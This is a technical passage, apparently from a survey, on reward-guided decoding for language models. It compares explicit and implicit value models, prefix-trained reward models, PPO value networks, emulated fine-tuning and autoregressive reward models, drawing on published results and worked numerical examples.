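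Those estimates are probably too low. They count only the computation for the newest token, which assumes that the scorer can reuse its earlier work. DeBERTa reads text in both directions, so each new token changes its representations of all the earlier ones, and it has to process the whole text again. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average of 2.99 seconds per summary with a whole-vocabulary head, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier methods.

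Xie and colleagues also use a whole-vocabulary head, and present it as an improvement on the model of Mudgal and colleagues, which they describe as single-score. That description doesn't fit the original paper well. Mudgal and colleagues count one call to the value model per generated token and describe obtaining the scores for all next tokens together. CD-Q would also be very slow to train with a single-score head, because each target requires a prediction for every possible next token.

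A whole-vocabulary head is fast, but it gets little training signal at each position. The loss that Xie and colleagues use compares the final reward with only one of the head's outputs, the score for the token that actually came next. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at each position in a training response, the other 31,999 scores have no target.

Those other scores can still be informative because the network shares its weights across positions. It can learn from many reviews that "awful" tends to lead to a low sentiment reward, and apply this to a new sentence. But the scores are extrapolations, and they are least reliable for tokens that rarely or never appeared in similar contexts. A single-score model also has to extrapolate to unfamiliar text, but it processes the candidate token through all its layers, while a model with a whole-vocabulary head has to predict each token's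 effect without receiving that token as input.

Strong guidance can turn such an error into a bad choice of token. At γ = 5, overestimating a token's value by 1 multiplies its odds by 148. A simple safeguard is to apply guidance only to the base model's most likely tokens, as FUDGE did with the top 200. Another, which takes more compute, is to force several different next tokens at the same prefix during data collection and have the base model complete each response, so that the training data contains direct comparisons between tokens.

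A third design attaches a small scoring head to the base model itself. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (July 2026) applies this to a system that recommends items by generating short sequences of codes. It keeps the generator frozen and trains a light head on the generator's internal representations to score every candidate code at each step. This avoids running a second large network, but the head works only with that generator's representations, so a new base model would need a new head.

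### Why a reward model misjudges unfinished text

ARGS, an earlier guided decoding method, skips the value model and applies an ordinary reward model to each unfinished response. Rashid and colleagues showed in 2024 that nothing in the usual training makes these scores meaningful. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two finished responses, so two reward models can agree on every finished response, and have exactly the same loss, while giving completely different scores to unfinished ones.

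An extreme example is a reward model that gives zero to every unfinished response and the correct score to every finished one. The model would have a perfect training loss, but it would have no effect on guided decoding until the last token.

Real reward models are unlikely to behave like this, because a network that has learned to recognise rudeness in complete replies will usually recognise it in half a reply. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) proposes checking this for a particular reward model by correlating its scores for partial responses with its scores for the finished ones. The paper does this for a DeBERTa model on 50 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, building up the partial responses in fixed-size blocks of tokens.

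A high correlation in such a test would not by itself show that the scores are useful for guidance. If the partial response is nearly complete, there is little left to predict. And if some prompts lead to low rewards whatever the response, partial and final scores will correlate across prompts even if the reward model can't correctly rank two continuations of the same prompt.

Incomplete text can also distort a reward model's scores. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a cut-off word can lower the score of a response that is otherwise better than the alternatives. Scoring at the end of a sentence avoids this problem, but the reward model still rates the text so far rather than its likely continuation. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) avoids partial scores by having the language model complete each candidate before the reward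 model scores it, which requires generating much more text.

### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues proposed training the reward model on prefixes as well as full responses. They assumed that if people preferred one response to another, the first 10 tokens of the preferred response were also better than the first 10 tokens of the other, and likewise for other lengths. This needs no new responses from the base model. On summaries of Reddit posts, a random sample of prefixes one and a half times the size of the original dataset was enough, and larger samples made little difference. Training took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

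They compared the methods by average reward on 100 prompts, using a separate reward model for the evaluation. The summaries came from GPT-2 Large and the answers to general instructions from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Summaries | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled decoding, FUDGE loss | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
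| Ordinary reward model on prefixes (ARGS) | 1.57 ± 0.21 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes, sampled | 2.36 ± 0.20 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |

ARGS chooses tokens greedily, so the fair comparison is with the greedy version of prefix training, which had a higher average reward than ARGS on both tasks. With GPT-4 as the judge, the sampled version won against ARGS on 73 percent of the summaries. On general instructions, it won 42 percent of comparisons, tied 23 percent and lost the rest.

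ARGS also did much better than controlled decoding on summaries, even though controlled decoding uses a value model trained for unfinished text. The controlled decoding baseline barely improved on unguided text, which suggests this value model had learned little. The theorem about arbitrary scores therefore describes what can go wrong with an ordinary reward model, but a flawed score may still be more useful than a poorly trained value model. Best-of-10 beat every guided method on general instructions by a wide margin.

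Prefix training has its own weakness, which the same group describes in its 2025 paper: the scores depend on which responses happen to be in the dataset. For example, the best response in the dataset might share a prefix with two poor ones, while a rival response opens differently. The best response beats the rival, but the two poor ones lose to it. The shared prefix has then won one comparison and lost two, so the trained model scores it below the rival's opening, even though the best response begins with it.

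Rashid and colleagues make a similar objection to controlled decoding. In their example, one opening leads to a response worth 6 or a response worth −6, with equal probability under the base model. Another always leads to 4. The mean values are 0 and 4, so the value model prefers the second opening even though the first leads to the best response. They conclude that values should not depend on the base model, and propose scoring each prefix by the best response that could follow it:

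value of a prefix = highest value after any next token

Training enforces this rule one token at a time, so no one has to search through every possible response.

This is the same disagreement between mean and soft values. The soft value of the risky opening at γ = 1 is already about 5.3, so a developer can prefer that opening without abandoning the base model's probabilities. The score of the best possible response is the limit of the soft value as guidance becomes infinitely strong. Using this score is appealing because the same value model could in principle serve any base model. But the base model might almost never write the best response, and taking the highest of thousands of predicted scores tends to select the most overestimated one. With a whole-vocabulary head, most of those predictions are extrapolations.

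### Reusing the value network from PPO

Developers who fine-tune a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also get a value model. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tunes the language model towards a reward and trains a value network alongside it. Developers usually discard this network when training ends, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide the tuned model.

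PPO's value network was designed for unfinished text, but it predicts a different quantity from the mean value in controlled decoding. PPO penalizes the model at each token for moving away from the original model, so the value network predicts the final reward minus the penalties still to come, assuming the tuned model writes the rest.

If the model is perfectly tuned and later rewards are not discounted, this prediction is the soft value. The matching guidance strength is 1/β, where β is the size of the PPO penalty. Steering the original model with the network at that strength would reproduce the tuned model. Any further gain must come from correcting mistakes that remain after tuning, for example by looking several tokens ahead.

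Liu, Cohen and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to look ahead. Before choosing each token, the system runs simulations. Each one follows a promising path to a prefix that the search hasn't explored, scores that prefix with the value network and updates the average scores along the path. The system then chooses a token according to how often the simulations visited it.

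In a test of steering text towards positive or negative sentiment, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative, compared with sampling from the tuned model. Using the same value network to pick the best of 50 complete samples helped little or not at all. In a separate test, the search reduced toxicity by 34 percent. For helpful and harmless chat, it raised the win rate in human evaluation by 5 percentage points.

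A developer who uses a PPO value model in tree search should check the scale of its scores. Standard tree search gives unexplored branches a starting score of zero, but the PPO values could be in the tens. With values that large, the search stopped exploring and behaved like greedy decoding. Liu, Cohen and colleagues fixed this by starting each new branch at its parent's value.

### Value models for reasoning

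In mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer, so the reward needs no learned model. To train an outcome-supervised value model, Yu and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions from a language model, marked each as right or wrong by its final answer, and gave every prefix the mark of its complete solution. This means nobody has to judge the individual steps. The targets are the same type as in FUDGE, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the prediction that minimises the squared error is the probability of reaching a correct answer from that prefix.

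The labels are clean but can contain little information when success is rare. If a prefix leads to a correct answer 1 percent of the time, 100 completions contain one success on average, and more than a third of such sets of 100 contain none. This is a particular problem for the soft-value rule in Q♯, which depends on differences between small probabilities.

A value model can be small when the reward is easy to check. In one task from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a later study of guided sampling with flawed value estimates, a language model writes test cases for Python functions. The value network takes the 896 numbers that represent the current text inside Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, and passes them through a single layer of eight units. It has about 7,200 trainable weights, roughly a millionth as many as the value models of Xie and colleagues.

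The study repeated the data collection and training ten times, so its results show how much performance varies between value models built in the same way. Single training runs, which are more common in this field, can't show that variation. The study used the small network to compare sampling methods, and the test gives no evidence that the network would be large enough to predict helpfulness in open-ended conversation.

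### How accurate explicit value models are

Mudgal and colleagues' value models agreed with human preferences 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the value models kept about three fifths of the reward model's advantage over chance. With 1,500 test pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 1.2 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

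Mudgal and colleagues attribute it to noisy training data. They also trained the value models on Reddit conversations but tested them on a separate dataset of conversations with an assistant, which also supplied the reward model's training data. This difference in subject between training and testing may have contributed too.

The test used finished replies, for which a value model should match the reward model because there is nothing left to predict. Accuracy on half-written replies was probably lower. Mudgal and colleagues call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient.

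Xie and colleagues report that their value models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour did better, reaching about 80 percent accuracy on validation data within a few thousand training steps. Faithfulness, which measures whether a summary is true to the original post, took much longer to learn, and its accuracy fluctuated more. Xie and colleagues suggest that faithfulness is harder to predict because it depends on facts. A single wrong detail near the end can also make a summary unfaithful, which is hard to predict from an early prefix.

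The 80 percent and 63 percent figures are not comparable. Xie and colleagues do not define their accuracy measure. If it measured agreement with human preferences, the value models for helpfulness and harmlessness would be more accurate than the reward models they learned from, which reached only 73 and 74 percent. It more likely measures agreement with the reward model's scores, which is an easier standard to meet.

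A more direct way to check a value model is to sample many completions from the base model for each held-out prefix and compare their average reward with the predicted value. The developer should report errors separately for early and late prefixes, and test whether the value model correctly ranks different next tokens after the same prefix. Without the ranking test, a value model could look accurate just by recognising which prompts are easy.

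The check takes a lot of computation. If one token leads to success 50 percent of the time and another 60 percent, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about 200 completions from each. The check also covers only prefixes that the base model writes on its own. Guidance produces different prefixes, which is one reason some methods retrain the value model on guided responses.

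## Reading an implicit value model off two language models, and choosing between the kinds

A developer can avoid training an explicit value model if they already have a language model tuned towards the goal and the reference model it was tuned from. Together, the two form an implicit value model, which scores a token by comparing the probabilities that the two models give it.

### Deriving the score from the training objective

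Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning usually maximises

expected reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what this objective implies for individual tokens.

Consider the choice of the next token, t. Let r(t) be any reward that falls due at that token. Let V be the soft value of a prefix, which is the reward still to come if the tuned model writes the rest, minus the penalties still to come. The best probabilities for the tuned model maximise

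sum over tokens of tuned(t) × ( r(t) + V(after t) ) − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference)

This is the same trade-off that produced the combining rule for guided decoding, with 1/β in place of γ, so the solution has the same exponential form:

tuned(t) = reference(t) × exp( (r(t) + V(after t)) / β ) / Z

The highest total that any set of probabilities can reach in this trade-off is β × log Z. That total is also, by definition, the soft value of the prefix before the token, so Z equals exp(V(before t) / β). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

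β × log( tuned(t) / reference(t) ) = r(t) + V(after t) − V(before t)

The left side needs only two probabilities, which any pair of language models can provide. The right side is the reward for the token plus the change in soft value that the token causes.

When the reward rates only the finished response, r(t) is zero until the last token, and after that token there is nothing left to come. Here is a three-token response with invented values and a final reward of 0.9:

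| Token | V before | V after | Reward due | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| thanks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (end) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The scores add up to 0.6, which is the reward of 0.9 minus the starting value of 0.3. The values in between cancel, because each one enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For any complete response,

sum of scores = reward − V(prompt)

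Every response to a prompt has the same V(prompt), so the difference between two responses' totals is exactly the difference between their rewards. DPO uses this to train the tuned model without a separate reward model, adjusting it so that the responses people preferred have higher totals than the ones they rejected. For an unfinished response, the total is V(prefix) − V(prompt), so it can rank partial responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts.

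The derivation also removes a problem with ordinary reward models, which can score every finished response correctly and still give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. A tuned language model is more constrained because its next-token probabilities must sum to one after every prefix. If its total scores are right for every possible response, they determine the probability of each response and therefore the score of each token. This guarantee is weaker in practice because training covers only a tiny share of possible responses.

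Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that the token scores are meaningful anyway. They tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing an offer of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors, although the training data contained ratings only of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but a few worked examples don't show how often the scores change at the right words.

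The score's average over the reference model's choices is −β × KL(reference ‖ tuned), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Scores are therefore useful only for comparing candidates, and a negative score doesn't mean that a token is bad. The equation also holds for every pair of models, however poor the tuning was, because any language model is the best possible one for some reward. If the tuning went wrong, the score reproduces what the tuned model learned, including its mistakes.

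### The decoding rule

To steer a base model with the score, the system multiplies each base probability by a power of the ratio:

new probability = base probability × (tuned probability / reference probability)^γ / Z

Suppose the prefix is again "The film was", and a small model has been through tuning for harsh reviews. The probabilities of the small models are invented:

| Token | Base | Reference | Tuned | Ratio | Result at γ = 1 | Result at γ = 2 |
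|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| fine | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| awful | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

At γ = 1, "good" has a weight of 0.67 × 0.5, or 0.335, and "awful" has a weight of 0.09 × 4, or 0.36. Tuning left the probability of "fine" unchanged, so its weight stays at 0.24. At γ = 2, the ratios become 0.25, 1 and 16, so "awful" has by far the largest weight.

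The rule leaves out β, so the score is in units of the training penalty, and γ = 1 applies the change at the strength used in training. If the base model is the reference model, the result at γ = 1 is the tuned model. For any other base model, the result only approximates what tuning that model would have produced.

Raising γ is not equivalent to tuning with a smaller penalty. In the earlier choice between a safe branch worth 0.5 and a risky one that succeeds 30 percent of the time, a model tuned with β = 0.2 would take the risky branch 79 percent of the time, and a model tuned with β = 1 would take it 48 percent. Raising the β = 1 model's ratio to the fifth power looks like it gives the same overall strength as β = 0.2, but it lowers the figure to 40 percent. The soft values in the β = 1 model are calculated for weak guidance throughout the rest of the response, so they undervalue a branch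 that does well only under strong guidance. A developer who wants strong guidance should look for a pair whose tuning was also strong.

Ratios are least reliable for rare tokens. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the tuned model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 10, though the probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At γ = 2, guidance multiplies the token's weight by 100. Guiding only the base model's more likely tokens helps here too.

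### Emulated fine-tuning, proxy tuning and weak-to-strong search

Several published methods use this ratio under different names. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) wanted the effect of tuning a large model without tuning it. They took the log-probabilities of the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, added those of the 7-billion-parameter chat version and subtracted those of the untuned 7-billion-parameter version. They call this emulated fine-tuning, and it is the decoding rule at γ = 1.

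Their example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours places over dates, as the question requires, but doesn't reliably favour the right place. The large untuned model has the facts but may not answer with a birthplace. The ratio between the two small models' probabilities makes places more likely and dates less likely, and the large model's probabilities then select the correct place.

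Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three families of models with two sets of 256 questions, and used GPT-4 to rate the answers. On average, steering a large untuned model with a small pair closed nearly 70 percent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models, but less of the gap in helpfulness. When a large pair steered a small base model, helpfulness tended to improve more than accuracy. A small pair therefore seems able to pass on a way of answering, while most of the knowledge has to come from the base model.

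Proxy tuning also uses a pair of small models to steer a larger one. Rafailov and colleagues describe it with the same formula as emulated fine-tuning. They show that the log ratio is a value difference, which is why both methods resemble guidance with a trained value model. *DExperts* used a similar ratio in 2021, with an anti-expert in place of the untuned model.

The content of the ratio depends on the reference model. The Llama 2 pair consists of a chat model and a model with no instruction training, so the ratio covers everything from answering the question to declining dangerous requests. If the two models differ only by a final round of DPO, the ratio isolates the effect of that round. Pairing the same DPO model with an earlier ancestor would add the effects of all the intermediate training.

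Weak-to-strong search uses the ratio to choose between blocks of text. The base model samples several continuations from its own probabilities, and a beam search keeps the candidates with the highest summed log ratios. This ranking is justified because the terms in the sum cancel, leaving the partial response's soft value minus a constant. As in other blockwise guidance, the small models don't have to share the base model's vocabulary.

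Ordinary beam search on a tuned model also uses an implicit reward. It looks for the most likely response, and by the same algebra, a response's log-probability under a perfectly tuned model is its reward divided by β, plus its log-probability under the reference model, minus a constant. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this with their summarisation model on 256 posts, using five beams improved its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. A thorough search can exploit errors in implicit scores, just as it can in explicit ones.

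### Autoregressive reward models

*Autoregressive reward models* lie between the two kinds. Like an explicit value model, this type is one network that someone trains specially for guidance. Like an implicit one, it has the form of a language model and scores tokens by their log-probabilities. *GenARM* (2024) introduced the design, and *PARM* (2025) states its definition as

reward of a response = sum over tokens of log(probability of the token under the reward model)

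Training uses pairs of responses and raises the preferred response's total above the other's. During decoding, the system multiplies the base model's probabilities by a power of the reward model's probabilities. There is no reference model to subtract, so guidance takes one run per token instead of two, and that run scores every token in the vocabulary. According to *GenARM*, the method clearly outperformed earlier ways of steering a frozen model and matched methods that tune the model itself.

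Because an autoregressive reward model leaves out the reference model, it counts every possible continuation equally, however unlikely the base model is to generate it. This is a theoretical drawback compared with an implicit value model, which weights continuations by their reference probabilities.

Suppose opening A has two possible endings, with rewards of 1 and 0, and opening B has one ending, with a reward of 1. The base model chooses each opening half the time, and after A it writes the good ending 99 percent of the time, so the openings are almost equally good. A reward model whose totals reproduce the rewards exactly has to give A a probability of 0.58 and B a probability of 0.42, because A leads to more endings. Guidance at γ = 1 would then choose A 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under the soft-value rule. The omission also affects length. Log-probabilities are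 never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total, and training has to compensate when the better response is the longer one.

These effects might be small in a reward model that starts from a pretrained language model, because the pretrained model already gives little probability to implausible text. When there are several objectives, *GenARM* runs a separate reward model for each and adds their weighted scores. *PARM* instead trains a single reward model and adjusts some of its parameters to the user's preference weights, so guidance needs only one reward model run per token. *UniARM* (2026) proposes another unified model of this type.

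### Implicit scores for tokens, explicit scores for blocks

The clearest evidence that the two kinds of value model suit different jobs comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments on integrated value guidance, a method that adjusts tokens with implicit scores and ranks blocks with explicit ones. They built both kinds of value model from the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), using DPO for the implicit one and the FUDGE loss for the explicit one. They then used these models to steer GPT-2 models of 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters towards positive film reviews and good summaries. A separate reward model generated the training preferences and scored the results, so its score was the exact measure of success.

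Explicit scores helped much more than implicit ones on both tasks when used to rank blocks of five tokens. Implicit scores clearly improved the film reviews when used to adjust individual tokens, while explicit scores hardly changed them. The combination did best overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that sentiment often depends on a single word, such as "like" or "dislike", whereas a summary depends on wider context, but they acknowledge that they have no theory for the difference.

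Accumulated error may explain part of this. An implicit model scores a block by summing its token scores, so the errors in those scores add up too. If each token's score has an independent error of 0.1, the total for a 30-token block has an error of about 0.55. An explicit value model makes one prediction for the whole text, so its error needn't grow with length. In token-level guidance, the advantage shifts to the implicit model, because DPO trains the token probabilities directly. The candidates differ by one token, so their true values are often very close, and an explicit model can predict final rewards well on average while getting these small differences wrong.

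Liu and colleagues then moved to AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge. For the implicit scores, they used a public 7-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2 before and after DPO. Blocks were 30 tokens long, with two beams and two continuations from each. The win rates below include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

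| Base model | Unguided | Implicit, tokens | Implicit, blocks | Explicit, blocks | Implicit tokens and explicit blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.04% | 10.09% | 11.96% | 13.76% | 16.46% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.93% | 16.07% | 18.57% | 19.32% | 20.72% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.51% | 19.62% | 22.77% | 27.50% | 26.51% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.58% | 25.32% | 28.62% | 32.49% | 33.75% |

The scores are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and current ones are far stronger, but the comparison between methods is still useful. The paper's main results are increases in win rate from 19.51 to 26.51 percent for Mistral and from 25.58 to 33.75 percent for Mixtral. Most of both increases came from ranking blocks with explicit scores. Adjusting tokens with implicit scores alone changed the win rate by less than one point on every base model. On Mistral, explicit ranking alone did slightly better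 than the two methods combined.

A second set of value models, which the researchers trained themselves from Llama 2 7B, gave similar results. The combination beat explicit ranking alone by 2.6 and 1.9 points on the two Llama 2 models but trailed it by 0.3 points on Mistral and 1.6 on Mixtral. With 805 prompts, a win rate of around 27 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of these gaps are too small to interpret individually. The pattern across both sets is more informative, since adding implicit token scores helped in all four tests on Llama 2 models and in one of four on the others. Both implicit pairs were built on Llama 2, which suggests that the relation between the guidance model and the base model matters.

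Explicit ranking, by contrast, produced the study's most dependable result. It beat the best of four complete samples in all eight tests, although both methods kept four candidates.

The evidence against explicit scores for tokens is weaker. Liu and colleagues didn't compute win rates for this arrangement, but they reported average scores from separate reward models, including UltraRM. With the first set of value models, the average UltraRM score rose only from 1.24 to 1.26 on Llama 2 7B, but fell from 2.05 to −8.01 on Mistral and from 1.89 to −3.58 on Mixtral. They used the guidance strength that had worked best on Llama 2 7B, which may have been far too high for the other models.

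The tokenizer may also be part of the problem. Liu and colleagues write that all their models use the Llama 2 tokenizer, yet they name a reward model built on Llama 3 as the starting point for their explicit scores. If the value model and the base model split text into tokens differently, scores for single tokens would suffer most, while scores for 30-token blocks would barely change. With the second set, whose explicit model started from Llama 2, Mistral's score fell less, to −0.85, and Mixtral's slipped only to 1.74. These results show that this explicit guidance was badly set up for some base models, but not that explicit scores are generally unsuited to tokens.

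### A contrary result from Merge and Guide

Xie and colleagues used explicit scores at every token and found that they worked well. Their base model was itself a merger of tuned models that changed with the user's preference weights, and they guided it with one value model per objective. The hypervolumes were:

| Objectives | No guidance | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 9.457 | 9.647 | 10.952 |
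| Helpful and harmless | 6.873 | 7.118 | 7.175 |
| Faithful and good summaries | 2.563 | 2.636 | 2.582 |

Explicit guidance was 13.5 percent ahead on helpfulness and humour, 0.8 percent ahead on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 2 percent behind on summaries. The paper gives no error ranges, and each value model seems to come from a single training run, so only the helpfulness and humour result is large enough to need an explanation.

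Xie and colleagues' explanation is that the humour policy, a tuned language model, was unstable. When they tuned it with PPO, it kept exceeding the limit on KL divergence, so they had to end training early. An implicit value model inherits the faults of the tuned model it comes from. Predicting a reward by regression is simpler, and the explicit humour model converged quickly.

This explanation is plausible, and the derivation supports the mechanism, but the figures fit it less well. If the humour policy were the main problem, implicit guidance should have done unusually badly on humour. Its gain over no guidance was 2.0 percent on humour, compared with 3.6 percent on harmlessness and 2.8 percent on summaries. The gains from explicit guidance varied much more, at 15.8 percent on humour, 4.4 percent on harmlessness and 0.7 percent on summaries. Comparing hypervolumes across tasks is only a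 rough guide, but the large gap on humour seems to come more from the explicit model doing very well than from the implicit one failing.

The gains from explicit value models also tended to be larger when the reward was easier to predict. They were smallest on summaries, where faithfulness was hard to learn. A reward that separates jokes from other text may also depend on a few recognisable words and constructions, which would suit token-by-token guidance.

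There is a further reason to expect small gains from the implicit models, whether or not the policies were stable. Xie and colleagues saved training time by making them from the same tuned policies that they merged into the base model. If the base model were exactly one of those policies, the decoding rule would become

tuned × (tuned / reference)^γ = reference × (tuned / reference)^(1 + γ)

Guidance would then only exaggerate a change the base model already contains. An explicit value model is trained separately and can supply information the policies missed. In the actual system the base model is a blend, so the overlap is partial, but it affects all three tasks and would help explain why the implicit value model's gains were modest on each.

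The reused policies were also trained on mixed rewards. The humour policy's reward, for example, included some helpfulness, so its ratio is not a pure score for humour. This probably matters little, since a merging method that corrects for the mixture raised the hypervolume only from 9.614 to 9.654. Retraining the humour policy until it converges, perhaps with DPO, while keeping everything else the same would test the instability explanation directly, but Xie and colleagues don't report doing this.

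### Why the two studies disagree

The output head of Xie and colleagues' explicit models scores the whole vocabulary in one run, while that of Liu and colleagues' gives one score to each text. Liu and colleagues' value model should be more accurate because it processes the candidate token before scoring it.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives a term for implicit models that compares the tokens of a training response with those of the response being scored. The term is never negative when two tokens match but can be negative when they differ, so what a model learns about "polite" may carry over poorly to "courteous". A head with a single output avoids this because it has no separate weights for each token. A whole-vocabulary head does have them, so by this argument Xie and colleagues' explicit models should share some of the weakness of implicit ones,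 which makes their result more surprising.

Training data and rewards are a better candidate explanation. In the GPT-2 experiments, DPO learned directly from the preferences, while the explicit model learned from a reward model trained on those preferences, so its training was less direct. In Xie and colleagues' study, the explicit models had the more direct training. They learned to predict the same rewards that later determined the hypervolume, while the implicit models had to learn from those rewards through PPO, which is harder to run well. In each study, the kind of value model with the more direct training did better at the token level.

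Guidance strength probably contributed too. Xie and colleagues chose γ for each task on validation data, from values between 0.1 and 5. On AlpacaEval, Liu and colleagues reused one setting for all the base models, which may be why their explicit token guidance did so badly on Mistral. The tasks also differ, and a value model has less to recognise in a broad instruction benchmark than in a test for jokes. Model size explains little, because both studies used value models of about 7 billion parameters in their larger experiments.

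No study has varied these factors one at a time, so the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the rule of using implicit scores for tokens and explicit scores for blocks. Using explicit scores for blocks has good support. Whether implicit scores are the better choice for tokens depends on how well the particular value model is trained and how well its strength is set.

### Comparing the costs

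An implicit value model runs two networks for every token, the tuned model and the reference model, while an explicit one with a whole-vocabulary head runs one. If all the networks are the same size, guided decoding for a single objective therefore takes three times the base model's computation with an implicit value model and twice with an explicit one. With two objectives, Xie and colleagues' formula gives five times for implicit guidance and three times for explicit. But their implicit models all share one reference model, so a system could run it once per token and reuse the result, which would reduce the implicit figure to four times.

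The extra run matters much less when the pair is small. Two 7-billion-parameter models add about 20 percent to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter base model. Mitchell and colleagues also made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast, without changing the distribution of the output, by letting the small tuned model draft several tokens for the full system to check together. Drafting saved time because the large model substantially altered the draft at only a few positions.

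In a timing test on Llama 2 70B, Liu and colleagues also found that block ranking added little time and that the implicit token scores accounted for most of the overhead of their combined method. They conclude that ranking blocks alone may be more efficient in practice. The test used a single sample, but the win rates support the same conclusion.

The implicit kind takes less training when the tuned policies already exist. Xie and colleagues' implicit models required no additional training, while each explicit model took about 22 GPU hours. Teams that have tuned nothing themselves can use public pairs, such as Tulu 2 before and after DPO. Without a suitable pair, a team would have to tune a language model for each objective before it had any score. Regression on an existing reward is then simpler and avoids the instability of PPO.

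For a single fixed goal, if the tuned model is the same size as the base model, it may be better to use the tuned model directly, which takes one run per token instead of three. An implicit value model is worth the extra computation when its two models are much smaller than the base model, or when users need to change the strength or balance of the objectives during decoding.

A team with a suitable small pair can try implicit token guidance first, starting at γ = 1, because the trial takes only inference time. A team with a reliable reward model but no tuned policy should train an explicit value model and first use it to rank blocks, where the evidence is strongest and a vocabulary mismatch does the least harm. Explicit guidance at every token is worth testing when the reward is easy to predict from a few words, as it seems to have been for humour, if the team chooses γ separately for each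 base model.

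## Checking whether a guidance model fits a base model

A value model can predict rewards accurately and still be a poor guide for a particular base model. Xie and colleagues call this the compatibility challenge. Guidance can only re-weight the tokens the base model offers, so if all the likely tokens are bad for the user's goal, the value model can do little more than favour the least bad ones. Xie and colleagues go further and conclude that each set of preference weights has its own best base model, and that a single fixed one will serve most users poorly.

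The first claim follows from the combining rule, with one qualification. A base model gives every token a nonzero probability, so exact values and unlimited guidance strength could in principle produce any text. In practice, errors in the values limit what guidance can do, because strong guidance magnifies them. The stronger claim needs evidence, because one base model might offer enough variety for everyone.

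A poor fit can have four causes, each with a different sign: the base model doesn't produce good candidates, the value model was trained on another model's continuations, the two models use different vocabularies or score scales, or one base model has to serve preferences that differ too much.

### Missing candidates

Suppose the token that leads to the best response has a base probability of one in a million, while another token has a probability of 0.6. The rare token's value is higher by 0.7. The two become equally likely when exp(γ × 0.7) equals 600,000, which requires a γ of about 19. At that strength, an error of 0.1 in a token's value changes its odds by a factor of 6.7. The vocabulary also contains thousands of other very unlikely tokens, and guidance this strong will promote any whose value the value model badly overestimates.

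Xie and colleagues tried guidance strengths (γ) of up to 5. If values lie between 0 and 1, guidance at γ = 5 can multiply one token's odds against another by at most 148. A token that starts out a thousand times less likely than another therefore remains less likely, whatever its value.

If the base model gives every good continuation a very low probability at some points in a response, raising γ improves the reward very little before the text starts to deteriorate. To confirm that this is the cause, a developer can take good responses from another source and compute the base model's probability for each token. Isolated rare words don't matter if the base model gives acceptable substitutes a reasonable probability.

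Sampling complete responses is a simpler test, but it can underestimate what guidance can achieve. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the base model writes strings of equally likely letters a, b and c, and the goal is to avoid c. With 30 letters, only about five samples in a million succeed, so best-of-N would need roughly 190,000 samples to find one. Accurate token-level guidance only has to multiply the probabilities of a and b by 1.5 at each step. The paper measures coverage by the largest factor by which the target's probability exceeds the base model's, either for whole sequences or for single steps. The factor for a whole sequence can grow exponentially with length while the factor for each step stays below 2.

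Coverage of whole responses still matters when the reward is imperfect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define a coverage coefficient as

C = average of (target probability / base probability), over responses written by the target

The target is whatever distribution of responses the developer would like to reach. If it consists of the best 1 percent of what the base model already writes, in the same proportions, C is 100. They measure the reward model's accuracy by its mean squared error on the base model's own responses, and prove that for any inference-time method there are cases in which the expected reward falls short of the target's by at least

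¼ × √(C × mean squared error)

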